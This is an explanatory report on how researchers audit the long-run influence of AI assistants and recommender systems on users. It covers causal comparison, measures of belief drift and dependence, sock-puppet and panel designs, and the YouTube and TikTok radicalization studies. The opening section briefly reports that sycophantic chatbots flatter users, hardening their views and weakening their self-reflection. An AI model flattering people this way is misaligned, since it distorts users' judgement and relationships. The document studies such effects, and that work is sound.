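# Auditing the long-run influence of conversational assistants on individual users

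## What long-run influence is and how an audit tries to detect it

The long-run influence of a conversational assistant is the difference that months or years of use make to the person using it. An assistant here means a general-purpose conversational AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Products sold for friendship or romance, such as Replika, are companions, and evidence about them may not apply to assistants. An audit is a systematic test of what a deployed system does to or for its users, and outsiders often run one without the operator's help.

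Any influence these assistants have now reaches a great many people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A month later, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Such counts run somewhat high. OpenAI's figure can count one person more than once if they have several accounts or devices, a problem the company's researchers acknowledge, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

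Long-term use may also have effects that a single conversation cannot. One conversation with a flattering chatbot can leave people with more extreme political views, or less willing to consider their own part in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) argues that the larger risk is that repeated affirmation may change how people experience the friends and partners who would otherwise have corrected their distorted judgements. An experiment that ends after one conversation cannot detect that change.

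### Influence as a comparison

Suppose that a woman has talked to an assistant most days for a year and now trusts her doctor less than she did. The change is real, but the assistant may have had nothing to do with it. Perhaps the doctor missed a diagnosis. The assistant's influence is the gap between the state she is in now and the state she would have reached over the same year without it, which is her counterfactual:

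influence = Y(use) − Y(no use)

Y is a score on whatever the auditor measures, here the woman's trust in the doctor, and both terms refer to her at the same date. The notation follows *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which set out Donald Rubin's statistical model of cause and effect. The woman either used the assistant that year or did not, so only one of the two scores can ever exist. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

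An audit can use her score from a year ago in place of the missing one if she would otherwise have stayed as she was. In Holland's example of a safe case, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on can reasonably assume that the room would have stayed dark without the flick. People are more likely to change on their own. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The participants as a whole ended the month slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, and the researchers noted that holidays or the season could account for both changes.

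Comparing use with "no use" also requires choosing what the person would have done instead. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, and the alternatives to an assistant vary widely. Without ChatGPT, the woman might have typed her symptoms into a search engine, called her sister, or let the matter drop. The assistant's influence could be large compared with calling her sister but nil compared with using the search engine. Fang and colleagues compared spoken with written chat, which can inform how a company should build its product but doesn't show whether people would be better off without it.

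Since nobody can observe both scores for one person, statisticians settle for averages over many people:

average influence = average Y(use) − average Y(no use)

The two averages can come from different groups of people, provided the groups are alike in other respects. But an average reveals little about individuals. If one user in a hundred moves 50 points on a 100-point scale and the other 99 do not move at all, the average influence is half a point. It would also be half a point if every user moved half a point, which would be much less worrying.

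### What can change in a person, and how researchers score it

A belief can change direction, as when someone who favoured a policy comes to oppose it. Researchers usually score this by asking for a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after exposure and subtracting. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants rated their confidence in an expert evaluation on such a scale and decided whether to approve a budget, both before and after an assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers counted a switch from approval to rejection as following the assistant. Recording both is sensible because a person can lose some faith in the experts and still make the same budget decision.

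A person's confidence in a belief can change even when the belief doesn't. Someone who leaned towards a view in January may be certain of it by June without having learned anything new. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, argue that assistants tend to cause this because people treat fluent, coherent and responsive replies as a sign that the content is sound. Their paper is a theoretical framework, so this claim is a hypothesis to test. To detect the effect, auditors have to ask users how sure they are as well as which view they hold.

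Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call such gradual shifts cognitive drift, which they define as caused by the assistant. The plainer term belief drift means a gradual change in a person's beliefs or confidence over repeated use, whatever the cause. It is the safer term because an audit has to establish the cause.

Dependence is continued need for or reliance on the assistant. A dependent user may be distressed without it, lose control over their use, or be unable or unwilling to manage alone. Fang and colleagues used one questionnaire for emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot, and another for problematic use, which means excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences. They also measured loneliness and contact with family and friends, to separate feeling isolated from being isolated.

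These instruments may not capture very well what users mean by dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, yet overall they scored on the "disagree" side of existing dependence scales. In their own words, they described handing over schoolwork, decisions and emotional problems to chatbots. Some also reported the kind of distress that the scales ask about. One felt "slightly distressed" when no chatbot was available, and another felt a need to talk to one to feel better when anxious.

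Auditors can use usage records instead of questionnaires, but these also need interpreting. In the same survey, people who described themselves as dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day and the others several times a week, while session length did not distinguish the groups. People may also value frequent use. In the ethnographic study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore often linked their accumulated use to a greater sense of control over their lives. Whether heavy use should be called addiction is disputed, and login counts will not settle the question.

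To compare results from different scales, researchers express them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. On many scales, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average. At the start of the study by Fang and colleagues, the average loneliness score was 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with an SD of 0.77. The score is the average of eight questions, so changing one answer by one step changes it by 0.125, or about 0.16 SD. An average effect of 0.1 SD is therefore smaller than one step on one question.

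Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little room for it to fall. The researchers took that "initial" reading after a week of use, so the baseline already included any effect of that week.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The word "audit" came to this field from research on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed tests to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one under the name Emily and the other under Lakisha, and counted the replies. A coin toss decided which employer received which name, so a difference in replies could be attributed to the name.

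Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed doing the same to internet platforms and distinguished five designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask ordinary users what they saw or collect their records. A scraping audit sends automated queries to the platform, a sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users, and a crowdsourced audit hires people to pose as users. Sandvig and colleagues saw little value in code audits, even where a company would allow one, because nobody can predict how a complicated algorithm will behave by reading it without its data. They also warned that noninvasive and scraping audits lack random assignment and so give weak evidence for causal claims.

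All five were meant to catch a platform treating people badly, through worse search results, higher prices or fewer job offers. In such cases the platform's output is the harm. Long-run influence is a change in the person, so a record of outputs covers only part of how it happens. Most research on influence has used three designs, first for recommendation algorithms and now for assistants.

A sock puppet is an automated account or simulated user that follows a script so that researchers can record the system's responses. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2023) describe a three-step procedure in *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*. The puppet first watches a set of videos, 32 in their case, from which the platform infers its tastes. It then opens a starting video and follows the recommendations ten levels deep, while the researchers record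 every video recommended. Finally, they compare puppets with different histories. To keep the comparison fair, Chandio and colleagues ran the puppets within seconds of each other, since YouTube's stock of videos changes constantly, and made at least eight identical runs in case YouTube was testing different versions on different accounts. They think choices like these explain part of the contradiction among earlier findings on whether YouTube promotes extreme videos. A sock puppet can measure how much of the content or behaviour under study reaches a user who acts in a given way, but because it has no beliefs, it can't show whether that exposure changes them.

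A log study analyses records of real use, such as viewing histories or conversations. It examines what people did instead of scripted behaviour, and it doesn't rely on their memories, which can be faulty. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50 per cent when researchers check reported behaviour against measured behaviour. Fang and colleagues found from their records that participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, with individual averages ranging from one minute to almost 28. But a log covers only what happens within the product. It contains a belief only if the user typed it, and it contains nothing about how the user would have lived without the product. Logs are also subject to selection, meaning differences that arise because people choose whether, how and how much to use a system.

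A panel is a group of people whom researchers survey or observe repeatedly. Researchers can use it to measure the outcome in the users themselves and to see what came first. *Chatbot Companionship*, a 2024 survey of people who use companion chatbots, found that heavier users had smaller social networks, but it leaves open whether chatbots crowded out friends or people short of friends turned to chatbots. Repeated surveys could help to tell these apart, but they would not rule out confounding, in which a third factor affects both how much someone uses the assistant and the outcome. A bereavement, for example, might both reduce someone's friendships and increase their use. Researchers can adjust only for the confounders they thought to measure. Panels also suffer attrition, the loss of participants before the end, and the people who leave may be the ones the assistant affected most.

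### What random assignment adds

Random assignment addresses the cause of confounding. If chance decides who uses an assistant, lonely and bereaved people end up in both groups in about equal numbers, as do people who differ in ways nobody measured. The difference between the group averages then estimates average influence. Researchers can add random assignment to any of the designs above. They can randomly assign different histories to puppets, an operator can change a feature for a random share of accounts, and a panel study can ask a random half of its members to stop using the product for a while, which makes it a deactivation experiment.

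Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to one of three kinds of conversation, so their experiment supports causal claims only about those two factors. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Those who used it for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, even after adjusting for where they began, but this is a correlation because usage time was not randomly assigned.

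Some participants will also not do what they are asked. Suppose researchers ask 500 randomly chosen users to give up their assistant for a month, leave another 500 alone, and find that only 300 of the first group comply. If giving up the assistant moves a score by 5 points for those 300, and nothing changes for the other 200, the two groups will differ by 3 points on average. This difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people followed the instruction, is called the intention-to-treat effect. It understates the effect on those who quit. Dropping the 200 from the analysis would be worse, because people who can give up an assistant on request probably differ from people who cannot, so selection would again bias the comparison.

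### How an assistant differs from a recommender

Most of these methods were developed for recommender systems, which choose and rank existing items. An auditor of YouTube can label a video as extreme once and then count how often the site recommends it. An assistant writes each reply anew, so there is no fixed set of items to label, and its influence may lie in what the reply emphasizes or omits. The auditor therefore has to judge large amounts of text by a standard that other people would accept.

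Users steer an assistant far more closely than viewers steer a recommender, because viewers steer by clicking, while a person talking to an assistant writes half of the exchange. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that prior beliefs shape the questions people ask. A man who asks why vaccines are dangerous will probably get a different answer from one who asks whether they are. Because his questions partly determine what he reads, an auditor who finds alarming text in his log cannot treat it as exposure he had no part in.

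Many assistants also keep a history of past conversations and adapt to it. An assistant may therefore respond differently to a fresh test account than to one with a year of personal conversations, and building up a realistic year takes far more than 32 videos. Even with the history fixed, the same question can draw different answers because the software picks its words partly by chance. A single transcript shows only one possible answer, so an audit of assistants also needs repeated identical runs, like those Chandio and colleagues made for YouTube.

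The product also changes during the study. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) lists the shifting, short-lived nature of online content among the main difficulties of auditing, and with assistants the whole model is replaced. The participants of Fang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in March 2025, talked to GPT-4o; by September 2026 OpenAI was presenting GPT-6 Astra. In a panel that runs for a year or more, participants may use several models in succession, and unless the researchers record which one each person was using, they cannot tell a change in the user from a change in the model.

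## The case that recommendation algorithms lead users to extreme material

The dispute over whether software gradually changes its users began with recommender systems, and most of it has been about YouTube. In 2018 Zeynep Tufekci, an opinion writer for the *New York Times*, published "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer". According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), she was one of the first to propose that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos because they keep people watching.

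The argument starts with YouTube's commercial incentive to keep people watching, since it sells advertising. Its recommender uses each person's history to predict what will hold their attention. If that is a stronger version of what they already like, the recommendations will lead them to more extreme videos. *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* (Brookings, 2022) gives the example of a viewer who starts with videos about taking up jogging and ends up with ultramarathons, and of another who starts with a presidential election and ends up with Holocaust denial. Recommendations drive around 70 per cent of views on the site, so viewers could reach such material without searching for it.

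The early evidence was suggestive. The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022) traces it to Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer. A few weeks after the 2016 US election, Chaslot reported that more than 80 per cent of the videos YouTube recommended favoured Donald Trump, whether the search began with "Trump" or "Clinton". In 2019 the reporter Kevin Roose wrote about Caleb Cain, a young man who said that YouTube had radicalized him. Cain's story shows that a person can become radicalized while watching YouTube, but not how common this is or whether he would have been radicalized anyway.

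YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline content", such as videos claiming that the earth is flat. Most academic auditors collected their data in that year or later, so they can't determine what the site recommended in 2016.

### Tracing commenters and recommendation paths

The claim can only be true if people are moving towards more extreme material. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, tested this on 349 channels. They put 85 in the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. Another 112 were "alt-lite" channels, whose owners disown white supremacy but entertain ideas close to it. The 84 "alt-right" channels promote ideas such as a white ethnostate. The remaining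 68 belonged to media companies and were included for comparison. Two of the researchers labelled most of the channels after watching at least five minutes of each. They agreed about 76 per cent of the time and discussed the rest.

The researchers had no viewing histories, so they used 72 million comments. They identified everyone who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos and looked for them again in 2018. Of the 619,501 they could still trace, about 12 per cent had commented on at least one alt-right video. The figure was under 4 per cent among people who had commented only on the media channels. The researchers also found that roughly 40 per cent of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the two milder groups.

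This is good evidence that part of the audience moved. A comment is a rough sign of agreement, but Ribeiro and colleagues read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticized the video. The movement was mostly slight, since about two-thirds of that 12 per cent had left just one or two comments on alt-right videos. It also has many possible causes. A person might have followed a link from another website, or held the views before finding the channels.

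To see whether YouTube could have led them there, the researchers collected more than two million video recommendations and about 14,000 channel recommendations between May and July 2019. They used these to map which channels led to which, and how often. A simulated viewer started at one channel and followed five links, choosing common links more often than rare ones. They ran this simulation 10,000 times from each group. Starting from the alt-lite, the viewer came across an alt-right channel in about 4 per cent of walks through channel recommendations, but in only about 0.05 per cent of walks through video recommendations. The second figure is probably too high, because more than three-quarters of the video recommendations led outside the sample and the researchers did not let the viewer follow those.

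Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that users were radicalizing on YouTube, but they made no strong claims about the recommender's role. Their crawler was not logged in, so the recommendations it recorded were not personalized.

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, drew much less cautious conclusions from similar data. They classified nearly 800 political channels and measured how recommendations flowed between the groups. They found that YouTube tended to favour mainstream media over radical or fringe channels, and wrote in the abstract that "we refute the popular radicalization claims". McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, objected that the result holds only for new users with no viewing history. The objection is serious because the radicalization claim was always about what happens once the recommender has learned someone's tastes. The same objection applies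 equally to the simulated walks of Ribeiro and colleagues.

The two audits' findings were also closer than their conclusions. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, later compared them and estimated that recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels about 5 per cent of the time in the data of Ribeiro and colleagues, and 16 per cent of the time in the data of Ledwich and Zaitsev, who denied the effect. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the teams labelled channels differently. Much of the disagreement arose because the teams tested different things. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether a path to extreme channels existed, while Ledwich and Zaitsev tested which way most recommendations pointed.

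### Adding a viewing history

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, gave 100,000 sock puppets watch histories. They divided the puppets into five political types, from very left to very right, and had each one watch 100 videos of its own type for 30 seconds apiece.

To work out a video's politics, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known partisan accounts those people followed, and calculated:

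slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R and L are the numbers of accounts on the right and left followed by the people who tweeted a video. If they follow 30 on the right and 10 on the left, the video's slant is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or +0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and videos at +0.6 or above counted as very right. The formula measures a video's audience, not its content, so a calm interview that right-wing people like to share will score as right-wing.

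After training, each puppet opened the YouTube homepage. The top recommendation was very right for 65.5 per cent of the very-right puppets and very left for 58 per cent of the very-left ones. YouTube offered partisans more of what they had been watching, though the top recommendation for very-left puppets was right-leaning or very right about 16 per cent of the time.

Each puppet then opened one of the training videos and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times. If the radicalization claim is right, the videos should grow more extreme over these 20 steps, but they barely did. The very-right videos that the very-right puppets watched had an average slant of +0.77 at the start and +0.79 at the end, and the very-left videos that the very-left puppets watched went from −0.75 to −0.79. These averages could not change much, however, because they included only videos that already scored beyond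 0.6. The share of very-right videos among the recommendations to very-right puppets may be a better measure. It rose to 1.7 times its starting level after one step and was about 1.4 times that level after 20, so YouTube did recommend more very-right material to these puppets, though the share peaked after the first step. The very-left puppets had no comparable increase.

Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had placed in categories such as alt-right and conspiratorial. These "problematic" channels made up 1.2 per cent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth. About 36 per cent of puppets were recommended at least one such channel, and the share ranged from 32 per cent of the centrist puppets to 40 per cent of the very-right ones. Over the whole trail, the very-right puppets received 22,146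 such recommendations and the centrists 16,101, out of similar totals.

How alarming that is depends largely on what counts as "problematic". The label here includes socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, which Ribeiro and colleagues had treated as the mild end of their scale, so some of the 36 per cent may have seen nothing more extreme than Joe Rogan. The count could also be too low, because only about a fifth of the channels at the twentieth step appeared on the lists. The researchers themselves seem to have become less alarmed. In the 2022 preprint they concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content", but in the published article they found no meaningful increase in extremity.

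In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) avoided the invented histories of puppets by using real people. In autumn 2020 the team, based at New York University, recruited 1,639 Americans who logged into their own YouTube accounts and installed a plug-in that recorded the recommendations. Each person started from one of 24 videos, assigned at random. Some participants then clicked on whatever interested them most. Others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation, so that their tastes could not affect the path but YouTube could still draw on their real history.

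Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people when they chose freely, but not when they followed the fixed rules. Whatever a person's politics, the recommendations narrowed and drifted towards moderately conservative videos, which Megan Brown described in an interview with The Markup as about as conservative as the *Wall Street Journal*. Brown and colleagues found no sign that YouTube, on average, led people to increasingly extreme material on their own side.

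In an earlier analysis, published by Brookings in 2022, the team looked for exceptions to the average among 527 participants who had followed fixed rules for 20 clicks. Fourteen of them, about 3 per cent, ended up in what the researchers called a rabbit hole, meaning that their recommendations were tightly bunched and more partisan than 95 per cent of all those in the study. That threshold is relative, so the fourteen did not necessarily all reach extremist videos. Brown has pointed out that 3 per cent of YouTube's audience would be a very large number of people. But the participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements for a single session, and the true share could easily be higher or lower.

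The 2022 analysis also found a very small gap between liberals and conservatives under the fixed rules. That gap is missing from the 2026 results, which suggests it was too small to rely on.

### Why audits of the same site disagree

Chandio and colleagues tested which of an auditor's choices matter by training some puppets on fringe videos about subjects such as the flat earth, and others on popular videos about the same subjects. Each puppet then started its trail from either an obscure or a popular video.

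The single starting video mattered more than the 32 training videos. Switching it changed the average audience of the recommended videos by 1.5 million views for puppets with mainstream training, and by 2.9 million for puppets with fringe training. Switching the training instead changed the average by 0.8 or 1.8 million, depending on the starting video. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in real accounts, where the two most recently watched videos had the most influence on what YouTube recommended next. If an auditor starts every puppet from a Fox News clip, the recommendations may therefore reflect the clip more than the puppets' training.

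The results also depended on how many steps of recommendations were followed. The videos recommended at the first step had 13.7 million views on average, while those at the tenth had 6 million and came from a narrower set of channels. An auditor who stops early will therefore tend to find that YouTube favours the mainstream, whereas continuing would tend to show that it leads to niche material. Both findings would be correct, but neither would show that the niche material was extreme, since Chandio and colleagues measured popularity, variety and topic but not political slant.

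Several other choices that auditors worry about made no significant difference. Puppets with a YouTube account got much the same recommendations as puppets identified only by a browser cookie, which is reassuring about the audit by Haroon and colleagues, whose 100,000 puppets were not logged in. Watching a tenth of each video had the same effect as watching all of it, and the top and bottom recommendations were about equally popular. Clearing an account's history did change its recommendations. But most of these comparisons used only four runs of each version, so they could have missed small effects.

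The rule for choosing the next video can affect what a viewer is shown when that rule depends on the content. Chandio and colleagues cite a 2023 simulation in which a viewer who always accepted the next recommendation saw more and more niche videos, while YouTube-style recommendations gave less prominence to niche videos for a viewer who chose by taste. The two groups in the New York University experiment also differed in who was choosing, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) have since built a method on that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

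### TikTok, and how quickly an audit goes out of date

An audit can also be sound at first and wrong a few years later. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier sock puppet audits of TikTok, one of them more than three and a half years old (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team's code was no longer accessible, and another's lacked essential parts. TikTok banned five of the new puppets during the audit and 15 more afterwards.

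Earlier auditors had found that following a creator did the most to personalize the feed, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video had the largest effect. The feeds of two puppets that behaved identically were now only about 10 per cent alike, judging by the videos' hashtags, down from 35 per cent earlier.

The evidence that TikTok changed its algorithm is weaker than it looks. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their puppets' records from TikTok, the viewing histories were nearly complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. Following may have appeared to have little effect because TikTok never registered it. The lead for watching was also small, as watching made a puppet's feed only one or two percentage points less like its control's. The earlier auditors did not release the videos their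 puppets saw, so nobody can now distinguish a change in the algorithm from a change in what people were posting.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used more lifelike puppets and ran them for longer. The researchers assigned interests to the puppets, and a language model, GPT-4.1, used each video's description and transcript to decide whether the puppet should watch it. The 68 puppets spent up to an hour a day on TikTok, most of them for 15 days. In one experiment, each puppet began with videos from one side of a single contentious topic, but also watched cooking videos whenever TikTok offered them.

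| Topic (eight puppets each) | Videos on the topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

For the first three topics, cooking gradually took over the feed, which is the opposite of a rabbit hole. Politics quickly grew to between 60 and 80 per cent of the feed and mostly stayed there. Even with that much politics, the political puppets kept getting videos from the side they had started on, and the balance did not shift over the 15 days. Four other puppets that watched both sides received mostly left-leaning videos, although earlier audits of TikTok around the 2024 US election had found a tilt to the right. Pecher and colleagues suspect that current events played a part, and think an audit would need to run for months to establish a long-term trend.

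A puppet may also fail to acquire its intended political profile. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), puppets that only watched partisan videos did not acquire a recognizable one. Searching for partisan channels by name and then watching them worked for 17 of 20 puppets. An auditor who skips this check could report that TikTok treats left and right alike when the puppets had never acquired distinct profiles. Yan and Wu then opened the same election videos with the successful puppets. Left-leaning and right-leaning puppets saw nearly the same comments under each video, but on about a quarter of the videos the comments appeared in a markedly different order, which a count of recommended videos would not detect.

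### What a puppet's record leaves out

Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their puppets accepted every "up next" recommendation and that they had no data on what real viewers click. Their percentages therefore describe what a viewer would be shown if they never chose a video themselves. The researchers also could not measure attitudes, because puppets have none, but they expect exposure to have cumulative effects on real viewers. In the studies of real people, Ribeiro and colleagues followed comments and Brown and colleagues recorded one session of recommendations, but neither team asked the same people what they believed before and after.

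## The case that users' own preferences explain extreme viewing

Sock puppets that accept every recommendation have no tastes, but many researchers think users' tastes explain most extreme viewing. They think people who watch extreme videos went looking for them, and the algorithm mostly supplies more of what they already choose. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that exposure to extreme material is rare, that a small fringe with strong motives to find it accounts for most of it, and that recommendations push people, on average, towards moderate content. Three of the five authors had also worked on the main studies of what real YouTube users watch, so the review is partly a defence of their own findings. One of them, the economist David Rothschild, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is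 "very, very rare" for people who come to YouTube for baking videos to end up at Nazi websites.

If this view is right, people who watch far-right videos should also read far-right material elsewhere on the web, and watching many videos in a row should not lead them to new kinds of content.

### Four years of browsing records

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues checked both predictions in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021). They used records from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, whose panel represents Americans who browse the web on desktop computers. The records listed the pages that 309,813 YouTube users visited from January 2016 to December 2019, including more than 21 million video views.

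The researchers took political labels for 974 channels from the earlier audits by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Ledwich and Zaitsev. They merged these labels into five categories from far left to far right and a sixth, "anti-woke", which consisted mostly of the Intellectual Dark Web and channels opposed to "social justice warriors". About a fifth of the videos were no longer available, some because YouTube had closed the channel, as it did with InfoWars. Excluding these videos would probably have hidden some of the most extreme viewing, so the researchers estimated each one's category from what the same person had watched and read around the same time. They accepted only high-confidence estimates, so their counts are lower bounds.

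For everyone who watched at least a minute of these channels in a given month, they then calculated what share of that person's political viewing fell into each category. A clustering algorithm grouped people with similar shares, and the six groups it produced closely matched the six categories. More than 70 per cent of these people got at least 80 per cent of their political videos from a single category.

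The far-right audience was small. Over the four years, it shrank slightly while its total viewing time rose slightly, so the average far-right viewer watched more. The anti-woke audience grew in both numbers and viewing time, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it was a gateway to the far right. A stable audience size is only limited evidence against conversion, though, because new converts can replace people who leave.

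Between 36 and 41 per cent of views of far-right and anti-woke videos came from outside YouTube, 36 to 39 per cent came from another video, and the rest came from elsewhere on the site, such as the homepage or a search. Recommendations appear beside videos and on the homepage, so they could have contributed to more than half of these views. The records do not show how often they did, because they include what people clicked but not what YouTube recommended.

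The evidence from single sittings is better. Hosseinmardi and colleagues divided each person's viewing into sessions separated by sufficiently long breaks from YouTube, and found no trend towards more extreme videos as sessions went on. People who watched far-right videos also visited far-right websites, as one would expect if their interest did not depend on YouTube.

### Who watches, and what YouTube shows them

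Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) collected the missing data on recommendations in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They recruited 1,181 Americans through the survey company YouGov, oversampling heavy YouTube users and people with high racial or gender resentment. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited and saved a copy of every YouTube video page, including its recommendations. The saved pages also showed whether the person subscribed to the channel. Recording ran from July to December 2020, for a median of 133 days per person.

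The researchers used expert lists to identify 290 "extremist" channels, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The alternative list is broad and includes Joe Rogan's channel, which alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels, according to the study's 2022 preprint.

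Only 15 per cent of participants watched any alternative video, and only 6 per cent watched any extremist one. Just 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people, so the exact percentage is very uncertain. The heaviest viewers of alternative channels spent a median of 29 hours a week on YouTube, compared with a median of about 12 minutes for all participants.

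People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 per cent of views of alternative videos, and the equivalent figure for extremist videos was 85 per cent. Many of these viewers also held hostile views beforehand. In a 2018 survey, 851 of the participants had answered questions about hostile sexism, such as whether women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination. The researchers' statistical model predicted 0.4 minutes a week of alternative videos for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. The second figure is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 76 to more than 1,900 minutes, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not after the researchers took sexism into account.

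Chen and colleagues then gave "rabbit hole" a strict definition. They applied four conditions in turn and counted what was left after each.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video's channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
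| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

If only arrivals at extremist channels count, the last figure falls to 1 per cent of participants. But about 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube, according to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, and 1 per cent of them would be roughly 2.5 million people over about five months. Most would presumably watch one such video and move on.

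Subscribers also account for less of the extremist viewing that started with a recommendation. They made up only 49 per cent of the cases in which someone followed a recommendation to an extremist channel. The rest were people who did not subscribe to any extremist channel, although some of them were probably already watching one.

### Why puppets and people give different results

Puppet audits found that following recommendations could lead to fringe material, but studies of real viewers found that most people reached it in other ways. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show that both findings can be true of the same algorithm. Horta Ribeiro also led the 2020 audit of YouTube commenters.

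The simulation had 600 users, 600 videos and five topics from far left to far right. Each user had a fixed level of interest in each video, and the far-left and far-right videos appealed strongly to only a few people. The recommender offered each user 20 videos that people with similar histories had watched. When simulated users picked from these at random, as a puppet does, the recommendations grew more extreme. For users who started from one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps.

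When users instead picked according to their interests, most passed over the extreme videos and the recommender offered them fewer. To judge whether the algorithm increased extreme viewing, the researchers compared it with what each user would watch if they could choose from the whole catalogue:

share chosen unaided = interest in the topic's videos / interest in all videos

If a user would choose left-wing videos 25 per cent of the time unaided, but half of what they watch through the recommender is left-wing, the recommender has amplified the topic for them. On average, users watched less far-left and far-right material with the recommender than they would have chosen without it. This was because the videos had a small audience, not because of the videos' politics. The researchers suggest that the same might be true of videos about Japanese carpentry.

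The simulation shows only that this explanation is possible. The researchers ran it with a single set of values and likened the result to an "existence proof". They also assumed that users' tastes never change, which rules out the possibility that critics of YouTube worry about most.

### Bots that replay a real person's history

A year later, Hosseinmardi and another group of colleagues, including Horta Ribeiro, published evidence from the real site, gathered in a counterfactual-bot experiment. They used bots that copied real people, objecting that earlier puppets, such as those of Haroon and colleagues, watched far more extreme material than any real user does.

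The researchers began with a history of 120 videos that a member of the Nielsen panel had watched in 2021 or 2022. Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, watched the first 60 in order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot, the control, then went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped copying the person and followed a rule for 60 videos. One always took the "up next" recommendation, another picked at random from the sidebar beside the video, and the last picked at random from the homepage. For each rule, the researchers calculated:

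gap = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

The researchers scored each video by its channel's place on a left–right scale, with zero in the middle and positive scores on the right. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counted as far right. If a user's next 60 videos averaged 0.15 and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.05, the gap would be 0.10, meaning the user chose videos further to the right than YouTube would have played. A negative gap would mean that the recommendations were pulling the user to the right.

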